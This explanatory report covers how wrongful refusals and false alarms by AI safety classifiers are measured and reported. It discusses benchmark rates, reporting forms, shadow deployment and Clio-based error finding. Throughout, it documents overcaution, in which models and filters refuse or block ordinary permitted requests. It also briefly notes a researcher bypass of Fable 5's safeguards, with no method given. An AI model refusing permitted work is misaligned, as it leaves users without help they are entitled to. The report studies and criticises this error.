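# Collecting user reports of wrongful refusals and false alarms in deployed AI systems

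## What a wrongful refusal is and how its frequency is counted

A user of Google's Gemini app reported on Google's support forum that the app had blocked a question about how to convert a document to Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, as a "security risk". The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) relayed this report, together with complaints about blocked fiction and roleplay after an app update in late August 2026. One complaint on a blog that exists to document AI's failings doesn't show how often Gemini does this, but it does clearly illustrate the error of refusing a harmless request on safety grounds.

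Chatbots such as Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that reply to text with text. Developers train these models to decline some requests, such as those for help building weapons, and several also use safety filters to check requests or answers. Over-refusal, also called wrongful refusal, means declining a request that the developer's own policy would allow. A false positive, or false alarm, is a harmless request or answer that a safety filter flags as harmful. A model can over-refuse without a filter, and a false alarm doesn't always lead to a refusal, because the system may pass the flagged request to another model. Developers also deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Anthropic, which makes Claude, did this with nearly all biology questions when it launched its Fable 5 model, according to the company's *Improving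 Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

Researchers outside the companies cannot always consult a developer's policy, so they define a wrongful refusal by the request. In *ORFuzz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave participants in a user study three conditions: the request is benign, the model refuses it, and the reason for refusing is related to safety. The last condition excludes refusals made because the model does not know the answer. Their stock example is a programmer who asks how to "kill" (stop) a Python process and is refused because of the verb. The example is dated, since none of the five models in their study refused that question.

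### Where a request can fail

An input classifier may block a request before the model answers, the model itself may refuse, or an output filter may withhold the answer or cut it off partway. The classifiers and filters are separate automated models, usually smaller than the one they guard.

A refusal that the model writes arrives as ordinary text, and nothing in the response marks it as a refusal. When a classifier blocks a request, however, the response carries a stop reason of "refusal" and usually a category such as cyber or biology, according to *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on Claude. If the block came before any output, the content is empty. Anthropic warns that benign work can trigger four of the five categories. Classifiers also check answers as they stream and can end one that is already under way, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming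 refusals*.

These checks cover more than the words the user typed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page for ordinary users, lists memory, files, web search results and material from connected services among what the classifiers review. A harmless question can therefore fail the checks because of a passage in a web page the model fetched, and the user may not know why.

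Some blocked requests still get an answer through fallback, which passes them to a less capable model instead of refusing them outright. Fallback is on by default in Anthropic's apps. When a cyber classifier flags a request to Claude Opus 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers it, the app notifies the user of the switch, and the conversation stays on the older model until the user changes it back. Fallback does not apply to attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. Programmers who use Claude through its API, which lets other software call the model, have to turn fallback on themselves.

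Fallback to another model complicates the count. If someone asks a harmless security question and gets a decent answer from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, that is a false alarm but hardly a refusal. Through the API, a conversation that has fallen back once usually goes straight to the fallback model on later turns for about an hour, without a new check by the first model's classifiers. One false alarm can therefore downgrade a dozen answers but count as only one flagged request.

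A benchmark usually reports a single refusal rate that combines blocks by the provider with refusals written by the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) measured the two separately. In August 2026, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test suites once to each of six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and used the status codes in the responses to distinguish blocks from written refusals. On OR-Bench-Hard, a suite of prompts that look dangerous but are labelled "benign", a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model wrote a refusal to a further 6.2%. The classifier therefore accounted for 73.7% of the over-refusals that a benchmark would attribute to Opus 5.

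Across all ten suites, which include some truly harmful prompts, Opus 5 had 794 blocks and 790 written refusals. The other models had far fewer blocks: 146 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 38 and 19 for the two Gemini models, and none for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini. Output filters acted only four times in nearly 46,000 conversations, but Jordan counts blocks that came during generation as input-classifier blocks, so the counts don't cleanly separate the two layers.

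Counting written refusals separately from classifier blocks changes how models compare. On written refusals alone, Opus 5 looks more permissive on OR-Bench-Hard than GPT-5.6 Sol, at 6.2% against 9.9%. Adding blocks raises Opus 5's rate to 23.6%, and Sol's would be lower even if all 146 of its blocks had occurred on this suite. Separate counts also matter for repairs, because retraining the model does not change a classifier that stops the request first.

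### Three rates from one set of counts

Suppose a filter checks 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and blocks every request it flags. It flags 95 of the harmful requests and about 500 (0.05%) of the harmless ones. These counts yield three different error figures.

| Measure | What it divides | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | All flagged requests by all requests | 595 / 1,000,000 | 0.06% |
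| False positive rate | Flagged harmless requests by all harmless requests | 500 / 999,900 | 0.05% |
| Wrong share of blocks | Blocked harmless requests by all blocked requests | 500 / 595 | 84% |

The filter allows 9,995 of every 10,000 harmless requests, yet about five in six of its blocks are mistakes because harmful requests are so rare in the example. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful, the same filter would catch 9,500 of them and wrongly block 495 harmless ones, and the share of mistaken blocks would fall to 5%.

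Only the flag rate can be read directly from a log. The other two require someone to judge which of the 595 flagged requests were harmless, and user reports could help with that. A user who complains of a wrongful block identifies one of the 500 harmless requests that were flagged, but can't see the other 499 or the rest of the million requests.

Published reports sometimes blur the flag rate and the false positive rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines the flag rate as the proportion of queries refused. Anthropic's filter against weapons-related requests, run in "shadow" mode on production traffic (real user requests) from December 2025 to January 2026, had a flag rate of 0.05%, against 0.38% for an earlier system. The paper also presents this result as an improvement in false positives. When harmful requests are as rare as in the table, the two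 rates are nearly equal, but when they are common, the flag rate overstates the harm to innocent users. The word "flag" can also mislead, because the filter's first stage passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage for a closer look, roughly a hundred times as much as the system would have refused.

Two models can refuse about equally often and be wrong at very different rates. In the tests behind *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for screening genetic designs for danger, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 94 of 200 screening calls and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 89. But 37 of Sonnet's refusals were for the 100 harmless sequences, compared with 18 of Opus's. If refusing to examine a toxin was right, 39% of Sonnet's refusals and 20% of Opus's were wrong. One could fairly object that screening for toxins is defensive work and that all of these refusals were wrong.

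Machine-learning papers often report precision, which here means the share of refusals that were right. The share that were wrong is one minus precision. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), for example, treats refusals of benign requests as false positives, which lower a model's precision.

Anthropic charges for a refusal that arrives before any output only in some categories, including biology. Its programmers' guide describes these as the categories with low *volumes* of false positives, while its help page for users describes them as the ones with the lowest false positive *rates*. Those are different claims, because a category that few people use can have a low volume of false positives but a high rate. Anthropic gives no figures for either.

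### Requests and sessions

A filter looks much worse when its flag rate is reported per session rather than per request. Suppose that 5% of sessions contain at least one flag, that every session has 20 requests, and that flags occur independently. If *p* is the chance that a request is flagged, a session has no flags with probability (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting that equal to 0.95 gives *p* = 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.26%. Conversely, a filter that flags 0.05% of requests flags at least one request in about 1% of such sessions.

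Flags within a session are unlikely to be independent. A conversation about malware analysis is likely to draw several flags, and one about recipes none. Anthropic tells users who switch back to Opus 5 after a fallback that the same safeguards may trip again while the original request remains in the conversation. If each affected session contains exactly one flag, the rate per request is 0.25%; if every request in those sessions draws a flag, it is 5%. Assuming independence gives a rate near the bottom of that range. A reader therefore cannot calculate the rate per request from "5% of sessions" without knowing how long the sessions were and how the flags clustered.

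### What over-refusal benchmarks measure

An over-refusal benchmark is a fixed list of prompts that look harmful but that its makers consider harmless. The tester sends each prompt to a model and divides the number of refusals by the number of prompts. Every model gets the same list, so the result is useful for comparing models or versions of one model. It cannot show how often real users meet a wrongful refusal, because that depends on what they ask and how often they ask it, which the list doesn't record. The makers also choose prompts that are likely to be refused, so the refusal rate should be higher than in ordinary use. OR-Bench's hard set consists of prompts picked to make at least three models refuse, and Zhang and colleagues count it as a success that their 1,855 prompts draw over-refusals 63.56% of the time on average across ten models.

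The choice of prompts can change the measured rate greatly, even for a single filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a false positive rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05% on chemistry questions from GPQA, a much harder one. Outside testers of Fable 5 encountered fallback on every prompt of one benchmark, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Rates also vary widely between models. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) paired speech that sounds harmful on its own with background noise that reveals an innocent scene, such as a sports match or a kitchen, and found refusal rates from 17.8% to 66.2% across 12 audio models.

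Even with a fixed list of prompts, someone has to decide which replies are refusals. The easiest method is to look for stock phrases at the start of the reply. Jordan compared this method with the verdicts of two judge models over the whole set of prompts and found that it overcounted refusals for some models and undercounted them for others. It put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, compared with the judges' 20.9%, because that model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, it gave 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%, because Opus 5 words its refusals more conversationally. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) still uses a variant of this method, counting a reply as an over-refusal if its opening is close enough to a standard refusal template, whatever text follows.

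People may disagree with a test set's "benign" labels. Zhang and colleagues had 20 people rate a tenth of the prompts in several test sets, and the raters judged about half of the prompts labelled benign in OR-Bench's hard set to be harmful. Nearly all of them objected to a question about voicing controversial opinions online "while avoiding detection". Some of Opus 5's 23.6% on that suite may therefore be refusals that most people would approve of. The rate also depends on the denominator. Zhang and colleagues divide over-refusals by all the prompts in a set, including those their raters judged harmful, and get 13.4% for the model Llama 3.1 on OR-Bench. Dividing by the benign prompts alone, as Yang and colleagues do, would roughly double that figure.

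## How developers collect reports from users and volunteers

A user report starts with a request that somebody made for their own purposes, unlike a benchmark prompt, which comes from the benchmark's makers. Users can only report a wrongful refusal if they notice it. To make a useful report, they also need to know which part of the system caused the refusal and where to send the complaint.

### What a user needs to know before reporting

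When Fable 5 falls back to an Opus model, the app announces the switch and labels the answer with that model's name, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Fable 5 initially also had a hidden safeguard, which Anthropic made visible in June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. API responses also name the model that answered, but Anthropic leaves the refusal category empty when a refusal fits none of the named policy areas.

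OpenAI shows a similar notice in Codex, its programming agent. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for the GPT-5.3-Codex model, describes a message that appears in the command-line version when a classifier reroutes a request to a less capable model. Account warnings can be vaguer. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a Codex user complained that the email didn't identify the activity that triggered it.

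According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if a customer's API traffic looks suspicious often enough, OpenAI temporarily cuts off the customer's access to its strongest cyber models, and requests to them return an error. The cutoff can cover a whole organisation if the customer hasn't given each end user a separate identifier. A harmless request may therefore fail because of what a colleague sent the day before, and the person who sent it couldn't find the cause by examining its wording.

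It can be just as hard to tell which layer refused. In April 2026, a customer of Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, posted *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters* (Mujtaba, 2026) on Microsoft's public Q&A site. Mujtaba reported refusals of prompts about booking medical appointments, even with the adjustable filters for violence and self-harm at their loosest setting. Another forum member first blamed a built-in safety layer that customers cannot adjust. The refusals stopped after Mujtaba moved the model to a different server region, and the same forum member then found it "highly plausible" that server load was responsible. A Microsoft moderator suggested that the GPT 5.4 models were stricter than earlier ones. Nobody in the thread established which explanation was right.

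People who use a model through another company's product also have to work out who can fix the filter, since it may not be the company whose product they are using. Cursor, a code editor, offers models from several developers. In *We are unable to complete this request*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a reply explains that the user's error message came from Anthropic's safety systems, and mentions a recent case in which words like "explode" in a game's code had caused trouble. A reply in another thread, *Request blocked by Anthropic*, directs the user to an Anthropic form.

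### Buttons, commands, forms and forums

The channels differ in how much they send and how much work they require.

| Channel | What it carries | Who can read it | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | Usually the whole conversation, and a comment in some products | The developer | Click a button beside an answer or warning |
| Feedback command | The conversation with code (Claude Code), or logs and optionally the session (Codex) | The developer, and the public if the user also opens a public issue | Type `/feedback` |
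| Appeal form | The user's case, tied to an account | The developer's safeguards staff | Log in to the affected account and fill in the form |
| Support ticket | The details that the user supplies | The developer's support staff | Collect the error message, time and request ID |
| Public issue tracker | Whatever the user posts | Anyone | Write up the problem |
| Forum | Whatever the user posts | Anyone | Write a post, and perhaps send the prompts privately |

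When a user clicks thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's ID before using it, and may train models on it, according to *Is my data used for model training?*. The stored record leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, but Claude's classifiers do read that content. If a passage in a Drive document sets off a false alarm, the report may therefore reach Anthropic without that passage.

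Rating an answer in ChatGPT allows OpenAI to train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Users therefore have a good reason not to rate answers in confidential conversations. Rating also has limited effects for the user, since OpenAI has warned that a thumbs-down doesn't immediately remove checks on an account.

The meaning of a click depends on where the button is. In the Playground, where programmers try out OpenAI's models, users can click thumbs-down next to the moderation warning, according to OpenAI's *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* A click there clearly means that the user disagrees with the filter. In June 2026, Anthropic asked users of its apps to click thumbs-down on the fallback answer, according to a company post reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. That click could mean that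 the switch to the fallback was wrong, or that the switch was fine but the answer was poor.

The feedback command in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sends the full conversation, including code. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company keeps these reports for five years, and users can also open an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and track bugs. The command is off by default for customers who use Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Those customers still see a satisfaction survey, which records only a rating. In a follow-up question, Anthropic may ask to upload the session. It keeps those transcripts for up to six months and says it does not train on them.

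OpenAI also directs Codex users to `/feedback` if they think a request was wrongly rerouted. The command sends logs to Codex's maintainers, according to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*. In the Codex app, users can choose to attach the session, according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting*.

Anthropic's route for API customers is less obvious. The June post told them to file the safeguard appeal form, but the help page it linked to currently covers banned accounts, paused organisations and mistaken warnings, and does not mention single blocked requests. The programmers' guide suggests contacting support with the request ID, but only for requests that a classifier mistook for attempts to extract the model's reasoning. An older guide, *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, sent customers with wrongly blocked requests to API support. If a company's harmless biology request is blocked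 before the model produces any output, the company pays for the refusal and has to guess where to dispute it.

When a clearly benign request keeps failing, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* asks users to include in their support ticket the exact safety message, the model and product, the date and time with time zone, the request ID, a short redacted description of the task, and the workspace name or ID. It tells them to leave out passwords and proprietary data. The ticket identifies the block precisely but doesn't include the conversation, so staff presumably have to find the original request in their logs, if it is still there.

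People often go public when the private routes seem slow. One user of Antigravity, Google's programming tool, appealed an account restriction through the official form and also sent feedback through the product. More than 72 hours after filing the appeal, the user posted the error ID on Google's developer forum, in *False Positive ToS Restriction Appeal*. In another thread there, *False Positive Trigger / Context-Blindness in Safety Layer*, a user had asked Gemini to play a rude character from a science-fiction series, and a filter stopped the conversation over insults such as "hairless ape". Someone advised replying with screenshots to a comment by a person called Logan. Screenshots don't usually include the request ID or the filter's verdict.

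Public posts let outsiders compare cases. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a personal blog, lists six GitHub issues that all report that words such as "token" or "vulnerability" trigger Codex's classifier whatever the user intends, and that the flag persists in later, unrelated sessions. Six matching accounts are better evidence of a common fault than one, although later posters may have read the earlier issues and copied their diagnosis.

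### From a report to a changed filter

Suppose a nurse asks Fable 5 what a patient's blood test means, a biology classifier sends the question to Opus 5, and she clicks thumbs-down. Anthropic has documented the first step that follows, storing her conversation, and has described the last in its account of the August 2026 update to the biology classifier. The steps in between are mostly inferred from what the work requires.

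Someone, or more likely a program, first has to separate the report from complaints about slow or incorrect answers. An engineer then has to reproduce the error by running the same conversation through the same version of the classifier. That may fail if the classifier has since changed or the text that triggered it is missing.

A reviewer then labels the report by comparing the request with the developer's policy. Even if the nurse is right that her question was harmless, the developer may change nothing, because the question may fall within the safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made that margin much larger in cybersecurity for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A reviewer would need to distinguish unintended blocks from those the company chose to accept.

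For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules for telling allowed content from blocked content, and described benign uses in more detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research requests. This check is essential because a classifier that blocked nothing would also have no false alarms.

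It is unclear where the nurse's report would enter this process. Anthropic tells users that reports of wrongly blocked requests help it narrow its safeguards, but it doesn't say in its account of the August update that user reports shaped the rules or the training data. Reports could plausibly help without becoming training examples. If several showed that the rules overlooked blood tests, staff could add a rule and generate many examples from it.

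How developers handle reports of the opposite error, a harmful request that the filter missed, is much better documented. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic reviewed their report with the US government, tested whether weaker models could do the same, and trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. A US government testing centre then examined both the old and new safeguards. All this happened within about three weeks of the model's release on June 9, 2026. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless coding requests.

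In the same announcement, Anthropic launched a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit such bypasses. It also planned to have a team watch the main submission channels around the clock and proposed a scale for rating the severity of each bypass. For wrongful blocks, it promised only to keep refining the classifiers. Giving bypasses more attention is understandable if one missed request could contribute to a catastrophe, but users who report false alarms have little idea who will read their reports or how long they will take to handle.

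A company can also settle a complaint by exempting the customer from the filter, which leaves it unchanged for everyone else. In the Azure thread, Microsoft's moderator asked for the prompts and the model's name by private message, presumably to reproduce the problem. The moderator also recommended applying for modified access, which lets approved enterprise customers disable content filtering.

### The FLARE-AI survey of reporting forms

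Researchers who find faults in AI systems can also use specialist forms. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, cybersecurity bodies and public databases of AI incidents. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. They identified five design challenges:

- **Finding the forms and understanding the process.** Many AI researchers did not know about existing options, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports.
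- **Unclear scope and incompatible categories.** Google's vulnerability programme defines four types of prompt attack but accepts reports of only three, and it sends content violations elsewhere.
- **Missing details.** The number of fields ranges from seven on one OpenAI form to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a security project. Developers said that they needed the model, its version, the access route and the user's location, but most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text.
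- **Little sharing between recipients.** Someone who finds a flaw in several companies' models usually has to report it to each company separately. The researchers found little evidence that developers publish reports or share them with competitors.
- **Too little guidance on illegal evidence.** Few forms warn people about material that may be illegal even to possess, such as child sexual abuse images.

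The missing details matter for false alarms. Mujtaba's refusals stopped after a change of server region, and a form that asked only for the model's name would not have recorded the region. Sharing seems less urgent, because a false alarm often comes from one company's own filter.

The forms' limited scope is the larger obstacle to reporting a wrongful refusal. Of the four developer forms in the survey, three take reports of vulnerabilities and the fourth takes reports of safety incidents. A refusal to answer a question about a blood test doesn't clearly fit either category. The survey didn't include thumbs-down buttons or feedback commands, where such complaints usually go, so its findings describe a related system built mainly for reporting dangerous behaviour.

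Longpre and colleagues also built their own form, FLARE-AI, which can send one report to several organisations. Reporters wanted a short form and recipients wanted a detailed one, so it requires six fields, offers up to 30, and shows some questions only when earlier answers make them relevant. Its definition of a flaw includes behaviour that violates a policy on "undesirable effects", which could cover over-refusal. But the form opens by asking whether the flaw has caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, and the nurse would probably answer no to all three. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, and their comments led to changes. Longpre and colleagues leave the form's effect on reporting rates to future work.

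### Volunteers who share their conversations

Data donation, in which users volunteer their conversation records for research or product improvement, can also capture refusals that nobody complained about. Users don't have to judge the response at the time, although donors are still self-selected.

*The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes one method, a Chrome extension that copies conversations from the web pages of ChatGPT and two common chat interfaces for other models. Users accept the terms once and receive a random ID without registering. A banner shows when the extension is recording and lets users pause it.

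The extension keeps each conversation on the user's computer for 24 hours, during which the user can rate or delete it. It then uploads what remains to a server, where a script removes names, addresses and phone numbers before the researchers publish the data. They warn that no shared text is fully anonymous, and that others may already have a copy of a published conversation by the time it is deleted. In a trial with ten people, half used the pop-up window to rate or delete conversations.

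By 2024, the ShareLM collection had more than 2.3 million conversations from over 40 models, including conversations from older public datasets. Researchers could search it for refusals without relying on the ratings. The ShareLM plug-in still had few users. It reads what appears on the page, so it would miss a classifier's output unless the site displayed it.

Researchers can also offer users access to a chatbot in return for their conversation logs. WildChat collected conversations through a third-party service built on ChatGPT's API. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that WildChat holds about 4.7 million conversations from 2.6 million users, nearly 95% of whom had only one conversation. The dataset therefore covers many different requests but rarely shows what a user did on later days after a refusal. Users also knew in advance that their conversations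 would be shared, and may have avoided sensitive subjects, including some likely to trigger filters.

Karnam and colleagues wanted longer histories, so they used the right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It lets people request the personal data a company holds about them. The researchers recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Participants requested their files from OpenAI and uploaded them to the researchers' website. They received $5 for their conversations, $2 for completing a survey, and between $1 and $3 for each type of optional file.

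The researchers collected 825,000 exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026. Participants had written most of their messages before they heard of the study, so being observed is less likely to have changed what they asked. The researchers did not collect the file with names and email addresses, but the conversations could still identify people, so they keep the data on secure servers and plan to delete it within three years of the project's end.

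Karnam and colleagues studied how people's use of ChatGPT changed, not how often it refused them. But their method could help researchers study wrongful refusals, because the donated files record the time and model for each message, and an optional file lists the answers the user rated. A researcher could find all the refusals in someone's history and see which ones that person marked with a thumbs-down. That would give a direct estimate of the reporting rate, at least for the thumbs-down button and people willing to donate their data.

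### Access programmes for verified professionals

Some specialists do legitimate work that resembles misuse, so developers treat them differently from ordinary users. A security researcher who tests a company's defences may send much the same requests as someone planning an attack. Developers may not be able to tell the two apart from the text alone, so they ask for evidence about the person.

Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for people whose legitimate defensive work is disrupted by its filters on Opus models. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives biology professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive safeguards. OpenAI's equivalent for security work is Trusted Access for Cyber. When OpenAI launched it as a pilot, individuals could verify their identity online, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed still more permissive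 models could express interest in an invitation-only tier. OpenAI's newer API rules tie each approval to a particular person or service, project, model and product, and require separate approval for the specialist models. OpenAI also accepts applications from some biology researchers at approved organisations.

These programmes collect information that a thumbs-down lacks, such as an applicant's job and purpose, which could help a reviewer decide whether an ambiguous request was harmless. But approval also removes many of the blocks that the applicant would otherwise encounter. Verified security professionals therefore have fewer false alarms to report, though they are among the people best able to recognise them in their field. Students and hobbyists without credentials still face the stricter filter. According to Vaughan's list of GitHub issues, the verification process for Trusted Access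 has also at times blocked accounts that were already experiencing false alarms.

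## The case for aggregate statistics

Every request to a deployed model passes through the developer's servers, so aggregate statistics can cover people who never complain, including those who never noticed that a filter had flagged their request. Thumbs-down clicks, appeal forms and donated conversations reach the developer only if a user decides to send them. The developer also knows the total number of requests, so it can turn a count of flags into a rate. It can also run two filters on the same requests to see where they disagree. Complaints don't allow that comparison, because they come from different people who encountered different filters in different months.

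Anthropic's researchers use aggregate statistics to control false alarms, though they don't present this as an argument against user reports. Sharma and colleagues, who built the first Constitutional Classifiers to filter weapons-related requests, made a low false positive rate a condition of deployment because false alarms frustrate legitimate users. They set fixed limits on false positives and chose the blocking thresholds within them. One limit allowed the false positive rate to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat. Their prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, and an improved version brought the false positive rate down to about 1.74%. A developer that only counted complaints could have learned that the prototype refused too much, but could not have set such a limit or checked whether a new version met it.

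### Shadow deployment and random sampling

In a shadow deployment, a new filter receives a copy of each request and answer and records whether it would have blocked them, without actually blocking anything. A live filter changes the traffic it is supposed to measure, because a blocked user may rephrase the question three times, which adds flags, or give up, which removes requests. Shadow deployment avoids this. It also reveals errors before they deprive anyone of an answer, whereas users can complain only afterwards.

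A shadow deployment's log gives only the flag rate, so people or a model still have to label a random sample of requests, and they may disagree about which requests should be flagged. Labelling a sample of all traffic is wasteful when flags are rare. At a flag rate of 0.05%, a sample of 5,000 requests would contain two or three flags on average, and about one sample in twelve would contain none.

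Sampling the flagged requests separately takes less reviewing. Suppose reviewers label 400 of them and judge 300 to be harmless. Then an estimated 75% of flags are wrong, give or take about four percentage points. If the system flags 0.05% of requests and nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate is about 0.75 × 0.05%, or roughly 0.04%.

Comparing two filters can take even less labelling. Suppose an old filter flags 730 requests in a million, a new one flags 500, and 400 of these are the same requests. Reviewers only need to label the 330 that the old filter alone flagged and the 100 that the new filter alone flagged. If most of the 330 were harmless, the new filter has removed false alarms, but if most were harmful, it is just more lenient. Users can't supply this comparison because they don't see both filters' verdicts on their requests.

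### Anthropic's two measurements

Both production figures that the debate relies on come from Anthropic. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta do not appear to have published comparable ones.

Sharma and colleagues took 5,000 random conversations from Free and Pro users of Claude.ai. They measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused with and without classifiers trained to block chemical-weapons content. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations out of 5,000.

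Later texts describe this number differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who built the next generation of classifiers, call it a "refusal rate of 0.38%", although it was an increase over the model's own refusal rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which summarizes their work for a wider audience, calls it an increase but says that it occurred "on harmless queries". The sample was random, so some of the 19 blocked conversations may have been harmful.

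Anthropic's announcement of the first classifiers described the rise as "not statistically significant", meaning that chance could plausibly explain it. Whether that is right depends on how one treats the 19 conversations. If they are simply 19 extra blocks in a random sample, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the sample) is

0.38% ± 1.96 × √(0.0038 × 0.9962 / 5,000) = 0.38% ± 0.17%,

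or about 0.21% to 0.55%. That range excludes zero.

The announcement instead gives each system's total refusal rate its own error bar, as if the two rates came from separate samples. Suppose the model refused 1% of the conversations without classifiers and 1.38% with them. Treating these rates as separate samples gives an interval for the difference that runs from just below zero to about 0.8 points. The difference is no longer significant because the random variation in the model's own refusals is large enough to obscure the 19 extra ones.

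But the researchers tested both systems on the same 5,000 conversations, and the calculation should use that fact. If the classifiers checked the same answers that the unguarded model gave, they could only add refusals, so they would have caused all 19, and the narrower interval would be right. If the researchers generated new answers for each system, 19 would be a net figure. It might be 60 new refusals minus 41 that disappeared because the model happened to answer the second time, and a difference like that could well be due to chance.

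Even on the less favourable reading, "not statistically significant" is weak reassurance, because an interval that reaches 0.8 points is compatible with a rise twice as large as the one reported. On a site with a million conversations a day, 0.38% would be 3,800 conversations.

The second figure is the 0.05% flag rate of Cunningham and colleagues' final system during a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Sampling error is a much smaller problem here, since even a month with only a million queries would give a 95% interval of about 0.046% to 0.054%. Anthropic's summary again refers to "harmless queries", although the flag rate also counts any harmful queries that the system caught.

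The summary also claims an 87% drop from the first classifiers, which is the fall from 0.38% to 0.05%. That compares conversations with queries, and classifiers for chemical weapons with classifiers that also cover biological, nuclear and radiological ones. The two systems also guarded different models about a year apart. A comparison in Cunningham and colleagues' own paper gives a much smaller improvement:

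| System | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|
| Last generation, as rebuilt for the paper | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads question and answer together | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version of that classifier | 0.036% |
| Final system | 0.050% |

The drop from 0.073% to 0.050% is about 32%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one, so the 87% figure mostly reflects the choice of baseline. The final system is much cheaper to run, which could easily justify a few more refusals. These systems also guarded different models, so their traffic may have differed, and rates from different populations may not be fairly comparable even when both have denominators.

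### Finding a classifier's errors with Clio

An engineer cannot tell from a rate of 0.05% which harmless requests the filter gets wrong. Reading a million conversations to find out would be slow and intrude on users' privacy. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations without having people read them.

Clio first uses a model to summarise each conversation, for example by stating the user's task, with instructions to leave out private details. It converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups nearby summaries into clusters. A model writes a title and description for each cluster, and Clio arranges the clusters into a hierarchy that staff can explore on a map. In ordinary use, it also discards clusters that come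 from too few accounts. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of a run on 100,000 conversations at $48.81. When they tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, it identified the right broad category 94% of the time.

To look for classifier errors, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate a random sample of Claude.ai conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning each one was. They then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Clusters with many flags but low concern ratings were likely sources of false alarms.

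Aggregate analysis found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often wrongly flagged people who wanted advice on CVs and job applications, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details and Anthropic bans tracking individuals. The classifiers also flagged harmless programming questions that touched on security or networking, requests for help choosing a profile picture, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Anthropic uses some flags to monitor accounts, not only to block conversations, and a user who set off a silent flag would have had nothing to report. These cases are probably the best evidence that aggregate analysis can find false alarms that complaints would miss.

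But the method treats the model's concern rating as the correct answer, so it misses errors that the model and the classifier share. If both overrate the risk of security questions, for instance, the model's high ratings would hide the false alarms. Averages over a cluster can also hide a small group of wrongly flagged conversations among many that the classifier judged correctly. Tamkin and colleagues call Clio's results a starting point that needs further checking, and they warn that Clio cannot prove a pattern is absent.

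Tamkin and colleagues' other main warning is that Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so it is not useful for a problem that appears once or twice. They have extreme misuse in mind, but the same limit applies to false alarms. If a filter blocks the only three people who ask about an obscure veterinary drug, k-means will probably put their conversations in a large cluster about animal health, where they barely change the average flag rate.

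### When a small average hides a large harm

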